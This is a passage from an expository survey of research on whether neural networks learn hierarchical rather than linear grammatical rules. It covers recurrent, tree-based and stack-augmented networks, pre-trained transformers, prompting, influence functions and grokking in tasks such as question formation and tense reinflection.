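All 48% in the second column count as correct by first-word accuracy, but only 3% followed MOVE-MAIN throughout. In another 21%, the network copied the main auxiliary to the front and left the original in place, as children often do. In the remaining 24%, it put the main auxiliary at the front but deleted the other one. From "his newt who can giggle could swim" it would produce "could his newt who giggle could swim". Crain and Nakayama never observed that error in children, and neither rule predicts it. A network can therefore choose the right first word without having learned to move it.

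McCoy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the main auxiliary from the vector that a network's encoder produced for the sentence. This worked well for all the GRU and LSTM designs, including those that nearly always fronted the first auxiliary. The vectors in those networks identified the main auxiliary, but the networks had apparently learned to front the first one instead. The GRU with attention was unusual in that classifiers could recover the main auxiliary from its vectors but did poorly at recovering the fourth word of the sentence or the subject noun, which is always the second word. McCoy and colleagues suggested that this design did better because it ignored word order.

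### Nine recurrent designs

The 2020 study varied two parts of the network that have no obvious connection to grammar. One was the recurrent unit, the arithmetic that updates the network's record after each word. It was either a simple recurrent network, a GRU or an LSTM. The other was attention. Without attention, the decoder has only the encoder's final vector to work from. With it, the decoder also receives, at each output word $i$, a weighted sum of the encoder's vectors for all the input words,

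$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_i[j]\,E_j$$

where $E_j$ is the vector after input word $j$ and the weights $\alpha_i$ determine how much each one contributes. In location-based attention, the network computes the weights from the decoder's own state alone, so it settles where to look before it has any information about what is there. In content-based attention, it also uses the vectors $E_j$ themselves.

McCoy and colleagues trained each of the nine combinations 100 times and took the median. The table shows which rule each design followed more often on the withheld questions.

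| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | failed on familiar sentences | MOVE-FIRST | MOVE-MAIN |
| GRU | MOVE-FIRST | MOVE-MAIN | MOVE-FIRST |
| LSTM | MOVE-FIRST | MOVE-FIRST | MOVE-FIRST |

Changing the type of attention reversed the preference in simple recurrent networks and in GRUs, but in opposite directions. With location-based attention, GRUs and LSTMs differed sharply, although engineers often treat them as interchangeable.

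McCoy and colleagues traced part of that difference to the way the two units store information. The LSTM updates its cell state by

$$c_t = f_t \, c_{t-1} + i_t \, g_t$$

where $c_{t-1}$ is the old content, $g_t$ is the new content, between −1 and 1, and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are separate numbers between 0 and 1. If both gates stay near 1, the stored value can grow with every word, so it can serve as a counter. The GRU has only one gate for both jobs:

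$$h_t = z_t \, h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\, \tilde{h}_t$$

The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the new content, so it always stays between −1 and 1. This limit, called squashing, makes counting difficult. Counting words amounts to tracking their positions, so a network that counts easily might more easily learn a rule about "the first auxiliary".

To test this, McCoy and colleagues built an LSTM whose two gates were rescaled to add up to 1, and a GRU with two separate gates. The squashed version of each network chose the main auxiliary more often than the unsquashed version. Squashing does not explain the whole difference between the networks, because the GRU still chose the main auxiliary more often than the LSTM when both were squashed and when neither was.

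Changing only the random seed could also make a large difference. Among the 100 simple recurrent networks with content-based attention, first-word accuracy ranged from 17% to 90%, so a researcher who trained only one could have reported a preference for either rule. Similarly, in the 2018 study, one LSTM with attention scored almost perfectly while most of the other 99 scored low. The learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step, and the number of hidden units also seemed to matter.

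A median can also hide which sentences a design gets right. The simple recurrent network with content-based attention nearly always chose the right auxiliary after clauses like "that does visit the walrus", and nearly always chose the wrong one after clauses like "that the walrus does visit". MOVE-MAIN applies to both in the same way, so the network must have learned something else.

### Tense reinflection

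To check whether the preference for MOVE-MAIN was general, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with agreement. In tense reinflection, the network receives a past-tense sentence and a marker, PAST or PRESENT, and has to copy the sentence or put it into the present. "Swam" is the same for singular and plural subjects, so the network has to choose between "swims" and "swim". For "my zebra by the yaks swam", AGREE-SUBJECT matches the verb to "zebra" and gives "swims", while AGREE-RECENT matches it to "yaks" and gives "swim". In training, sentences like this appear only with PAST, and both rules give the same verb for every sentence marked PRESENT.

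The main score is main-verb accuracy, the share of test sentences in which the main verb has the right form, and it serves the same purpose as first-word accuracy. The networks chose the right verb at least 87% of the time, and their errors were mostly in its ending alone, so a low score means they followed AGREE-RECENT.

All nine designs overwhelmingly chose AGREE-RECENT, including the two that had preferred MOVE-MAIN. This contradicted the most natural reading of the 2018 result, that a GRU with attention prefers hierarchical rules in general, because such a network should have chosen AGREE-SUBJECT too. McCoy and colleagues had concluded in 2018 that a learner with no built-in commitment to hierarchical rules could learn one through a combination of hints in the data and biases hidden in its design. The 2020 results still allow this for questions. McCoy and colleagues did not identify what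 had favoured MOVE-MAIN, but they mention as a possibility word-sequence statistics of the kind that Kam and colleagues found behind the success of bigram models.

### Networks built around trees

McCoy and colleagues also tested networks designed to favour hierarchy. The ordered-neurons LSTM has a constraint on its memory but no access to the grammar of its sentences. Under this constraint, some numbers in the cell state always change at least as much as others. The numbers that change least can hold information about a long phrase while the rest change with the shorter phrases inside it. This network got 93% of familiar sentences right and began only 5% of the withheld questions with the main auxiliary.

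A tree-based GRU receives the correct syntax tree along with the words. Its encoder works upwards from the words, repeatedly combining the vectors of two neighbouring units into one for the phrase they form, until a single vector represents the sentence. For "my yak does giggle", it combines "my" with "yak" and "does" with "giggle", and then combines the results. The decoder does the reverse, repeatedly splitting vectors into two, from the sentence vector down to single words. McCoy and colleagues tried a tree-based encoder and a tree-based decoder separately and together.

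| Encoder | Decoder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| word by word | word by word | MOVE-FIRST |
| tree | word by word | MOVE-FIRST |
| word by word | tree | preferred MOVE-MAIN but failed on familiar sentences |
| tree | tree | MOVE-MAIN |

The fully tree-based network put the main auxiliary first in 99% of the withheld questions and got 69% of them right word for word. It was also the only network to prefer the hierarchical rule in tense reinflection, with a main-verb accuracy of 94%, although AGREE-FIRST would do equally well there.

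The tree-based network's decoder received the tree of the correct question, so it had the question's structure before producing any words. But the trees did not force it to follow the hierarchical rule, MOVE-MAIN. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 tree-based and 100 ordinary GRUs on unambiguous data, which included sentences where MOVE-MAIN and MOVE-FIRST give different questions. Some training sets followed MOVE-MAIN and others followed MOVE-FIRST, which produces questions like "do my yaks that read don't giggle?" Both kinds of network reached 100% first-word accuracy on either rule. For agreement, the tree-based networks reached 99% on either rule and the ordinary ones 91%. Tree-based networks can therefore learn MOVE-FIRST, so their use of MOVE-MAIN after ambiguous training reflects a preference.

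Two further experiments separated the effect of tree-shaped computation from the effect of having the correct tree. In one, ordinary GRUs received the trees as brackets in the text, so that "my yak does giggle" became "[ [ my yak ] [ does giggle ] ]". Their first-word accuracy rose but stayed below 50%. In the other, tree-based GRUs received wrong trees, which joined each word to everything after it regardless of the actual phrases. These networks did not tend to follow the hierarchical rule either. Of everything McCoy and colleagues tried, only building correct trees into the computation made networks tend to follow that rule on both tasks.

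They concluded cautiously that children's preference may require explicit reference to phrases. Even if it does, the trees need not be innate, since children might work out the phrases of their language from intonation or meaning before they learn to ask complex questions. The networks also lacked some of the evidence children have. Children hear intonation, see what people are talking about, and may hear a few questions that show which rule is correct.

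### Learning one rule from another

Children also learn many constructions at once. If agreement clearly depends on phrases, a child might assume that questions do too. McCoy and colleagues tested whether a network would do the same by training a GRU without attention on both tasks together. They included the examples that reveal the correct rule for one task and withheld them for the other. The added task made almost no difference.

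They suspected that the tasks looked too different, since the question data had "does giggle" where the tense data had "giggles". With "do" and "does" in both, the network still followed MOVE-FIRST when questions were the ambiguous task, but it now followed AGREE-SUBJECT when tense was. Even then, the network probably did not carry a principle over from one task to the other. It may simply have learned agreement from the question data, which include sentences for copying, such as "my zebras by the yak do read", that are exactly the outputs missing from the tense task.

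In *Structure Here, Bias There* (2021), Mulligan, Frank and Linzen paired tasks so that the training data for one, the helping task, included examples that distinguish the hierarchical rule from the linear one, while the data for the other did not. They also made a version in which the helping task followed its linear rule. If a network learns from the helping task that the language's rules depend on phrases, the hierarchical version should help more than the linear one. They found more transfer after adding the passive, which turns "the yak by the newt does amuse her walrus" into "her walrus is amused". The hierarchical rule for the passive moves the object to the front, while the linear rule, MOVE-SECOND, moves the second noun phrase, giving "the newt is amused".

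The networks were GRUs with attention, ten for each combination. The table shows the gain in full-sentence accuracy on the withheld type, in percentage points.

| Ambiguous task | Helping task | Gain over training on the ambiguous task alone | Gain over the linear version of the helping task |
|---|---|---|---|
| questions | passive | 31 | 35 |
| questions | tense | 14 | none |
| passive | questions | 10 | 17 |
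| tense | passive | 16 | 6 |
| tense | questions | 4 | 4 |

Training on the passive helped most with questions, and only when the passive data followed the hierarchical rule. Training on tense also helped with questions, but just as much when the data followed AGREE-RECENT, so that gain must come from something other than the rule, such as the greater variety of sentences. Mulligan and colleagues proposed that tasks help each other when they share operations. Forming a passive involves moving words, deleting words and making a verb agree, while forming a question shares only the moving and tense only the agreement. The researchers also note that the passive data may simply have contained more examples that distinguished between the rules. The networks did not consistently follow the hierarchical rule in any of these cases.

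They also tested how many deciding examples a network needs in its training data. Averaged over the helping tasks, first-word accuracy on questions was 36% with none, 47% with five, 55% with ten, 76% with a hundred and 91% with a thousand. For tense, main-verb accuracy rose from 8% with none to only 17% with a hundred, then to 74% with a thousand. The advantage from the helping task shrank as the number of deciding examples increased.

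These numbers are relevant to the old dispute over what children hear. Legate and Yang's eighteen examples make up 0.06% of the roughly 29,500 questions addressed to Nina and Adam. That share falls between those of ten and a hundred deciding examples among the task's 100,000 (0.01% and 0.1%). A GRU trained with that share of deciding questions would tend to choose the main auxiliary, but not reliably. However, an artificial language with a few dozen words is far easier to learn than English, and Legate and Yang's examples were not yes/no questions.

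### Transformers

By 2021 transformers had replaced recurrent networks in most applications, and BERT had done well on agreement. But BERT had been trained on a vast amount of ordinary text, so its scores did not show which rule a transformer learns when its training data fit more than one. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained small three-layer transformers from scratch on the ambiguous data, using ten random seeds, alongside GRUs and LSTMs.

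All the networks got at least 95% of familiar sentences right on average. On the withheld questions, the transformers' median first-word accuracy was 0.03%, the lowest of any design tested, and it hardly varied between seeds. The best recurrent design, a GRU with one kind of attention, had a median of 32.9%. Transformers also followed AGREE-RECENT in tense reinflection.

Petty and Frank added two tasks. In one, the network had to negate a statement. The training data fit two rules, putting "not" before the main verb or before the first verb, and the test sentences that distinguished them had the form "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing". Every design, recurrent or not, negated the wrong clause almost every time. In the other task, the network translated a sentence into a logical formula. "The boy by the king sees himself" means that the boy sees the boy, but a network that links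 "himself" to the nearest noun before the verb will produce a formula in which the boy sees the king. Transformers and GRUs nearly always made that mistake. LSTMs without attention gave the correct formula in a median of 65.8% of cases, another case of a recurrent design favouring a hierarchical answer on one task but not on others.

Petty and Frank concluded that large transformers succeed at grammar because of their training text, not their design. They tested a sequence-to-sequence transformer, trained it for a limited time, and scored only its output. Later experiments changed each of these conditions and got different results.

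### Adding a stack

The tree-based GRU needed correct trees, which children don't receive, and the ordered-neurons LSTM worked without trees but did not favour the hierarchical rule. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) looked for a design that would favour the hierarchical rule without being given trees. They added a stack, which many programs for analysing sentences use.

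A stack is a pile of items in which a program can read only the top one. The program can push a new item onto the top or pop the top item off, which makes a stack well suited to tracking clauses inside clauses. For "my walrus who doesn't sing does move", a program could push an item for the main clause, push another on reaching "who", and pop that second item when the relative clause ends. The main clause's item is then on top again when the program reaches "does", so it can identify "does" as the main clause's auxiliary, however long the relative clause was.

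Ordinary pushing and popping is all or nothing, which doesn't work in a network that learns by small adjustments. A differentiable stack performs every action to some degree. Suppose the network assigns 70% to pushing, 20% to leaving the stack alone and 10% to popping. The superposition stack, the simpler of the two that DuSell and Cotterell tested, computes the three resulting stacks and blends them in those proportions. The vector that the network then reads is

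$$r_t = \frac{\sum_{\pi} \psi(\pi)\, v(\pi)}{\sum_{\pi} \psi(\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ runs over the possible sequences of actions up to word $t$ that begin with a push, $v(\pi)$ is the vector that would be on top after that sequence, and $\psi(\pi)$ is the product of the weights of its actions. Nobody tells the network when to push or pop. It learns that from the errors in its output.

The other version, the nondeterministic stack, also has a few internal states and a small set of symbols that label the items. Its possible actions depend on both the state and the symbols, and it keeps a separate sum for each combination of state and top symbol. The network can therefore keep several analyses of an unfinished sentence at once and narrow them to one when later words resolve the ambiguity.

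DuSell and Cotterell built the stacks into transformers with five layers and about 200,000 weights. A stack replaced the attention in the middle layer. They trained each network to predict every word of both the input and the output, a choice that later proved to matter by itself. They averaged five runs for each design and scored the probability that the network gave to the right answer, instead of checking its best guess. The tasks included a version of tense reinflection with "do" and "does" in place of verb endings, and a German version of question formation, in which "dein Rabe, der gegessen hat, kann feiern" (your raven, who has eaten, can celebrate) should become a question beginning with "kann". The table gives the scores on the withheld sentences, in percent.

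| Task and score | Transformer | With superposition stack | With nondeterministic stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| English questions, first word | 64.5 | 32.5 | 73.2 |
| English questions, whole sentence | 0.5 | 3.9 | 31.8 |
| German questions, first word | 86.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Tense with "do", main verb | 14.5 | 37.0 | 47.6 |
| Tense with verb endings, main verb | 8.6 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| English passive, second word | 52.6 | 56.5 | 61.2 |

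The most striking result is for whole English questions, on which earlier networks without correct trees had typically scored 0%. First-word accuracy was again misleading for the plain transformer, which favoured the main auxiliary as the first word but gave a probability of 11.2% to the whole question that MOVE-FIRST predicts and only 0.5% to the correct one. With the nondeterministic stack, the probabilities were 1.8% for the MOVE-FIRST question and 31.8% for the correct one.

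The stack did not help with agreement in the same way. On tense with "do", the best network still leaned slightly towards AGREE-RECENT, and on the original version of the task all of them followed it almost completely. The five runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 points for the 31.8% and over 30 points for all three passive scores, so the differences in the last row mean little. The stack falls short of the standard McCoy and colleagues set in 2020, which was a hierarchical choice on both tasks, but it comes closer than other networks that get no trees and train only briefly.

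The networks in all these experiments saw no deciding sentences. Trees may matter less once a network trains on natural text, which contains such sentences. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, trained ordinary transformers on text with each sentence's syntax tree written into it as extra symbols, much like the brackets that had failed with GRUs. On BLiMP's minimal pairs, a model with 500 million weights trained on BBC news scored 82.8% with trees and 72.3% without. A model with a billion weights, trained on about 100 billion words and word pieces of educational web text, scored 81.8% with trees and 79.7% without. The models differed in both size and training text, so either could have narrowed the gap. On eleven tests of knowledge and reasoning, the best of the larger models with trees averaged 55.9%, and a model with meaningless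 filler symbols in place of the trees averaged 55.8%.

### How the design spread

The ambiguous-data design was easy for other researchers to use. McCoy and colleagues published their code, their data and the results for more than 3,500 trained networks, so anyone could test a new network on the same sentences and compare the results. Because results vary between random seeds, each kind of network has to be trained many times, and the networks are small enough to train dozens of times. The score is also easy to interpret, since 100% corresponds to one rule and 0% to the other.

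DuSell and Cotterell list eleven follow-up studies between 2021 and 2025 and call the design "an established experimental framework". By then, question formation and tense reinflection had become the usual tests for a hierarchical preference, and researchers often added the passive and the German versions.

Studies that reuse data also inherit its faults. Later studies of tense reinflection, for example, reused sentences in which the first noun is always the subject. DuSell and Cotterell found a similar problem in a German passive task from 2022. In its training sentences, the second noun phrase is always an accusative object, but in the generalisation set it follows a preposition and is in the dative. The linear rule therefore no longer matches the forms the network trained on, and even a plain transformer with no stack moved the right noun 99.7% of the time. The set also contained wrong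 forms of the German words for "lion" and "raven". DuSell and Cotterell corrected these but left the task out of their main results.

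## What pre-training on natural text adds, 2020 to 2026

Petty and Frank trained small transformers on artificial sentences, and the models followed linear rules. BERT, also a transformer, did well on agreement. One difference is that BERT had first been trained on billions of words from books and Wikipedia, a stage called pre-training. In a later stage, fine-tuning, training continues on a much smaller set of examples for one particular task.

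Researchers run the ambiguous-data test on a pre-trained model by fine-tuning it on the ambiguous examples and then testing it on the withheld type. When a network starts from random weights, its score shows which rule its design favours. A pre-trained model's score also reflects what it learned from its text, and ordinary English contains sentences that contradict the linear rules. A pre-trained model that scores high may have learned that English rules generally refer to phrases, or it may have learned the rule for questions itself and only need to apply it.

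### How much text RoBERTa needed

BERT does not write out sentences, so Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, fine-tuned it to classify questions as acceptable or unacceptable. The training questions all had the relative clause after "the man". For "The man who is going has seen the cat", MOVE-MAIN and the linear rule "front the last auxiliary" both give "Has the man who is going seen the cat?" The test questions had the relative clause after "the cat". For "The man has seen the cat who is going", the linear rule gives "Is the man has seen the cat who going?" In all 20 runs, BERT judged both the good and the bad question correctly in more than 99% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%.

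BERT could have managed this by using a rule for questions that it already had, so Warstadt and Bowman added an arbitrary task that no text could have taught it: detecting whether the verb inside an embedded clause is in the past tense. That verb always came first in the training sentences and second in the test sentences. BERT again relied on the clause rather than the position, which suggests a more general preference for structure. But on a fourth task, about where words like "any" can occur, it followed the linear rule. All 20 runs started from the same pre-trained weights, so their agreement does not show that a newly pre-trained BERT would behave the same way.

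Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured how the preference grows with the amount of text. They pre-trained twelve RoBERTa models (RoBERTa is a later version of BERT) on between 1 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books. They also tested the released RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion words.

The models then learned 20 invented sorting tasks, in which a linguistic feature and a surface feature separated the training sentences equally well. In one task, every sentence in the first group had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a", while sentences in the other group had neither feature. The test sentences had one feature without the other. To find the main verb, a model has to distinguish the main clause from a clause inside it, as MOVE-MAIN also requires. Warstadt and colleagues repeated each task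 with a few fine-tuning examples that only the linguistic feature sorted correctly, and looked for the share of such examples at which models switched to that feature.

| Words of pre-training text | Share of deciding examples at which most models switched |
|---|---|
| 1 million | no full switch, even at 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
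| about 30 billion | already switching with none |

Only the released model tended to choose the linguistic feature without any help, and even it often chose the surface one. When the fine-tuning data left only one feature to learn, most of the models learned it almost perfectly, including many with little pre-training. The models could therefore detect linguistic features with much less pre-training than they needed to prefer them. McCoy and colleagues had found the same gap in recurrent networks, where the main auxiliary could be identified from the vectors even when the networks fronted the other one. The figure of 30 billion is a rough guide, because the released model's text also included news and web pages that the smaller sets lacked.

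### T5 and BART on questions and passives

A model that only sorts sentences might rely on common word pairs, as the bigram models had done. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) went back to having models write out the question. They used two pre-trained sequence-to-sequence transformers. T5 learns to restore missing stretches of text, and BART learns to rebuild a whole text from a damaged copy. mT5 and mBART are multilingual versions of the two.

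The tasks were to form questions and passives in English and German. The English questions again pair a negated auxiliary with one that is not. German negation is a separate word that stays in place when the auxiliary moves, so the German sentences pair "können" (can) with "haben" (have). The passive task resembles Mulligan and colleagues' task, and its withheld type has a prepositional phrase after the subject. In "the zebra upon the yak confused your orangutans", the linear rule MOVE-SECOND would move "the yak" to the front instead of "your orangutans". The table shows the percentage of sentences of the withheld types in which each model moved the right word.

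| Model | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no pre-training | 11 | 33 | 5 | 44 |
| Transformer, no pre-training | 7 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| T5 | 87 | | 100 | |
| mT5 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BART | 96 | | 100 | |
| mBART | 59 | 82 | 80 | 98 |

The last column is weak evidence, because it uses the German passive data in which DuSell and Cotterell later found faults. The gap is wide in the other columns. The T5 models also got nearly every whole sentence right, except in the German passive, while the BART models were less consistent.

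The pre-trained models were much larger than the networks without pre-training, so size might explain the gap. To test this, Mueller and colleagues replaced the pre-trained weights with random ones and fine-tuned for up to 500 passes through the data instead of 10. The best score any of these networks ever reached was 50% on English questions and 30% on English passives, so size alone did not produce the preference. But the networks did not settle on the linear rule either, and Mueller and colleagues suspected that networks this large would need far more examples to learn any stable rule from scratch.

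Mueller and colleagues also checked whether mT5 could have copied the answer from its pre-training text. They searched a sample of 118.3 million English sentences for statements next to the matching question and found 13 such pairs, none of which contradicted MOVE-FIRST. Multiplying the rate of such pairs by the rate of relative clauses on subjects, they estimated that all of mT5's English text would contain about two pairs that did. This rules out learning from such pairs, but not from questions that stand alone, such as "Has the man who is going seen the cat?", which are much more common and also conflict with MOVE-FIRST. They considered it unlikely that the models simply matched familiar sentences, because some of the models' errors were ungrammatical, such as copying the main auxiliary to the front but also leaving it in place.

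In a further experiment, mT5 was fine-tuned on English questions, along with German statements to copy, and then asked for German questions. On the withheld type of question, it almost always put the right auxiliary first but almost never deleted the original. In the same test with passives, it moved the right German noun but left its case unchanged, kept the verb in the middle and inserted the English words "was" and "by". mT5 had evidently learned a series of steps from the English examples and applied them to German phrases, without drawing on any knowledge of how German forms passives.

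### Depth, width and kind of text

Mueller and Linzen compared T5 models of many sizes, all pre-trained on about 34 billion words of web text, to find out which part of the design matters. When they plotted accuracy on whole questions and passives against the number of weights, the slope was 0.70 if the extra weights came from more layers, 0.25 if they came from wider layers and 0.13 if they came from longer word vectors. A wide model with 4 encoder and 4 decoder layers had more weights than a narrow one with 12 of each, but it did no better on questions and worse on passives. They suggest that depth helps because each layer can build larger phrases out of the phrases in the layer below.

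They then pre-trained their own models on 5 million words of speech to children from the CHILDES archive or on about 10 million words of Wikipedia. These are the percentages of withheld questions that began with the main auxiliary, for models that differ only in depth.

| Layers in encoder and in decoder | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 8 |
| 4 | 58 | 35 |
| 8 | 73 | 46 |
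| 16 | 70 | 48 |

Width mattered here too, at least for Wikipedia, where the narrowest 8-layer model scored only 7%. But the kind of text mattered at every size. To get more than half of the withheld questions right, a model needed 5 million words of speech to children, 100 million words of web text or simplified Wikipedia, or a billion words of ordinary Wikipedia.

Mueller and Linzen attribute this to simpler words, simpler sentences or both, but their experiment did not separate the two. Another possible reason is that adults often ask children questions, which make up about 44% of all sentences in Legate and Yang's counts for Nina and Adam, while an encyclopaedia asks few. Adding the speech to 100 million words of Wikipedia lowered the score from 27% to 20%, and adding it to web text lowered it from 67% to 60%. The advantage depends on fine-tuning, since Aditya Yedetore and colleagues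 found in 2023 that networks trained only on speech to children did not acquire the hierarchical rule.

### Teaching the task in a prompt

Large language models can learn a task from a few examples in their prompt, with no change to their weights. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) used this to run the ambiguous-data test on ten models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each prompt had up to eight worked examples on which the two rules agree, followed by a new sentence. The test used 100 withheld sentences for question formation and 100 for tense reinflection.

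All the models except GPT-3 and the chat version of GPT-3.5 learned to handle familiar sentences. Results on the withheld sentences varied widely, and size did not explain the differences. CodeLlama, with 34 billion weights, did better on questions than Llama 2, with 70 billion, and both did better than Google's PaLM, with 540 billion. The models that did best tended to have trained on a lot of computer code. The researchers estimated that code made up about 20% of CodeLlama's text and 4% of Llama 2's. The best GPT-3.5 model was also trained on code. Code is full of blocks nested inside other blocks, and learning to keep track of them might teach a model something useful about clauses. But CodeLlama was also trained on 500 billion more words and word pieces and had extra fine-tuning, so the comparison with Llama 2 does not isolate the effect of code.

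An OpenAI model trained with human ratings of its answers generalised worse than a similar one trained on human-written examples, though Mueller and colleagues call this finding preliminary. Asking models to analyse the sentence before answering often helped on familiar questions but not on the withheld ones. When the analysis took the form of Python code with a variable for each part of the sentence, OpenAI's code model and GPT-4 both scored 97%. With nonsense words as variable names, the code model fell to 76% and GPT-4 only to 96%, so GPT-4 did not depend on labels like "main subject".

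On questions, the models usually fronted whichever auxiliary was not negated, so "The unicorn that has entertained the newts hasn't observed the yak" became "Has the unicorn that has entertained the newts observed the yak?" Their errors came from this rule, not from MOVE-FIRST. The examples in the prompt contradicted the rule, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that models favour it because questions more often begin with "has" than with "hasn't". If the main auxiliary is negated in half of the sentences, a model that always follows this rule scores about 50%, which could be mistaken for a weak preference for MOVE-MAIN. In tense reinflection, errors mostly followed AGREE-RECENT, although every model chose the hierarchical form more often than not.

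These models date from 2022 and 2023, and current ones are far more capable, so the scores are useful mainly for showing what distinguished one model from another. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) used prompts with ten examples to teach six large models either hierarchical or linear grammars, and reports that different parts of the models process the two types.

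### Which sentences do the teaching

If the preference for structural rules comes from text, the most obvious source is sentences that directly show which rule is correct. Researchers can test this by deleting those sentences, training a new model on the remaining text and measuring how much accuracy falls. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) did this for many of the constructions in BLiMP, and accuracy fell only slightly for both LSTMs and transformers. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, found no consistent drop, and accuracy on question formation even seemed to improve. They suggest that deleting the questions, which are complex sentences, left simpler text that was easier to learn from. The models must have learned from indirect evidence, meaning sentences that lack the construction but are informative about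 it.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for those sentences without deciding in advance what they would be like. They estimated the effect of each training sentence with an influence function,

$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

where the left side is the change in a test score $f$ if training had left out sentence $i$ of $N$. On the right, $g_i$ describes how the model's error on that sentence changes with each weight, $q$ does the same for the test score, and $H$ describes how the total training error curves around the final weights. The formula spares researchers from training millions of models, but for neural networks it is only an approximation.

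Dai and colleagues therefore checked this by retraining. For each of 15 constructions, they set aside the direct evidence and deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of their Wikipedia text. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than after deleting random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Deleting the indirect evidence for a different construction lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the indirect evidence was largely specific to each construction. The influential sentences also shared structural features with the construction far more often than random sentences did. Even for agreement across a noun, as in "the key to the cabinets", only about a third of the 60,000 most influential sentences were direct evidence.

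This suggests a more drastic experiment, which is to also delete sentences with a related structure. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, did so for agreement, and asked whether a model could make up for the loss with evidence from another language. They used a parser to sort Wikipedia sentences. The ambiguous sentences had no noun between any subject and its verb and no clause inside another clause. The deciding sentences had both an intervening noun and an embedded clause. Each model, a copy of the smallest GPT-2, trained first on 50 million words and word pieces of English, German, Russian or Japanese, then on 50 million of ambiguous English. The first-stage text was either all ambiguous or half deciding sentences. During the second stage, the researchers froze the transformer's layers, so that only the word vectors could change.

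The test was the English part of CLAMS, the suite adapted from Marvin and Linzen's templates. Scores are percentages correct, averaged over three random seeds, and gains are in percentage points.

| First language | First text all ambiguous | First text half deciding | Gain | Gain with no shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0 | 61.5 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| German | 52.8 | 54.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
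| Russian | 51.1 | 52.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Japanese | 51.2 | 51.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Models trained without any deciding sentences scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy fell much more than in the experiments that deleted only direct evidence, which fits Dai and colleagues' finding that much of what models learn comes from sentences with a similar structure. However, the scores do not show that the models preferred AGREE-RECENT. Yamaguchi and colleagues' ambiguous text had no relative clauses, so the models may have failed on the test sentences partly because those sentences were unfamiliar. The question data, by contrast, included a copying task that exposed networks to every type of sentence.

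The gains from the first language are small, and they were clear only for English and German in a statistical model that allowed for differences between runs and test items. On 130 natural sentence pairs from MultiBLiMP, the gain was 8.5 points for English, and no other language had a clear effect.

The last column comes from a variant in which Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced every word piece in the second text, even "the", with a new symbol. The two English texts then had the same grammar but no words in common, and the gain almost disappeared. Keeping 1,000 pieces shared brought the gain back to 5.8 points for English and raised it to 2.7 for German, though those pieces made up about 60% of the running English text. The result suggests that what these models learned about agreement was tied to particular words. But the layers were frozen, whereas developers normally let the whole network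 keep learning. A model could therefore use its earlier knowledge only through the word vectors, which made shared words especially important.

### Adding images

Children also see what people are talking about. If a child hears "a cat with glasses walks" and sees the cat walking, the scene shows that "walks" goes with "cat". In *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?*, Kuribayashi and Baldwin (2023) tested whether images help a network prefer AGREE-SUBJECT. They trained transformers to write captions for images, using captions in which the subject and the noun nearest the verb had the same number. The comparison models received random noise instead of images. To each training set they added 0% to 1% deciding captions, in which the two nouns differed in number.

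One set had 348,861 photographs with captions from the web, and the other had 15,000 drawings of coloured shapes, with captions like "two red rectangles with a black circle play soccer". With 1% deciding captions, the drawings sped up learning. After 100 training steps, a model given the drawings scored 90.6 and one given noise scored 33.2, on a scale where 50 is chance. After 500 steps both were close to 100. Models given photographs hardly differed from models given noise at any stage, and the same was true for ten different image-processing networks.

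Photographs are harder to use because captions often mention things the photographs do not show. The caption "boys with eyes like that drive me crazy" accompanies a picture of one boy, so the picture suggests a singular subject although the caption's subject is plural. Kuribayashi and Baldwin conclude that a learner may need help linking words to parts of a scene, such as following where a speaker looks or points.

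For the photographs, pre-training on text made far more difference than the images did. A network whose caption-writing part was a GPT-2 pre-trained on a large amount of text scored 95.6 on the web captions after 1,000 steps. Networks without this pre-training scored about 53 at that point.

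## Long training, training objective and data mix, 2023 to 2025

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that small transformers can sometimes learn MOVE-MAIN without pre-training on natural text. Earlier small transformers that started from random weights had failed on the ambiguous question data, and pre-training had seemed to be the remedy. The 2023 study trained ordinary transformers, with no stack or other added part, on McCoy and colleagues' artificial sentences for 300,000 steps. The networks began to follow MOVE-MAIN many thousands of steps after they had mastered the familiar sentences.

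### Training long past a perfect score

Murty and colleagues call this delayed change structural grokking. The term "grokking" comes from work by Alethea Power and colleagues in 2022 on small arithmetic problems, where a network first memorised its training examples and only much later began to solve new ones. In the grammar experiments, the network gets new sentences of the familiar types right from early on, but its treatment of the withheld type changes late in training.

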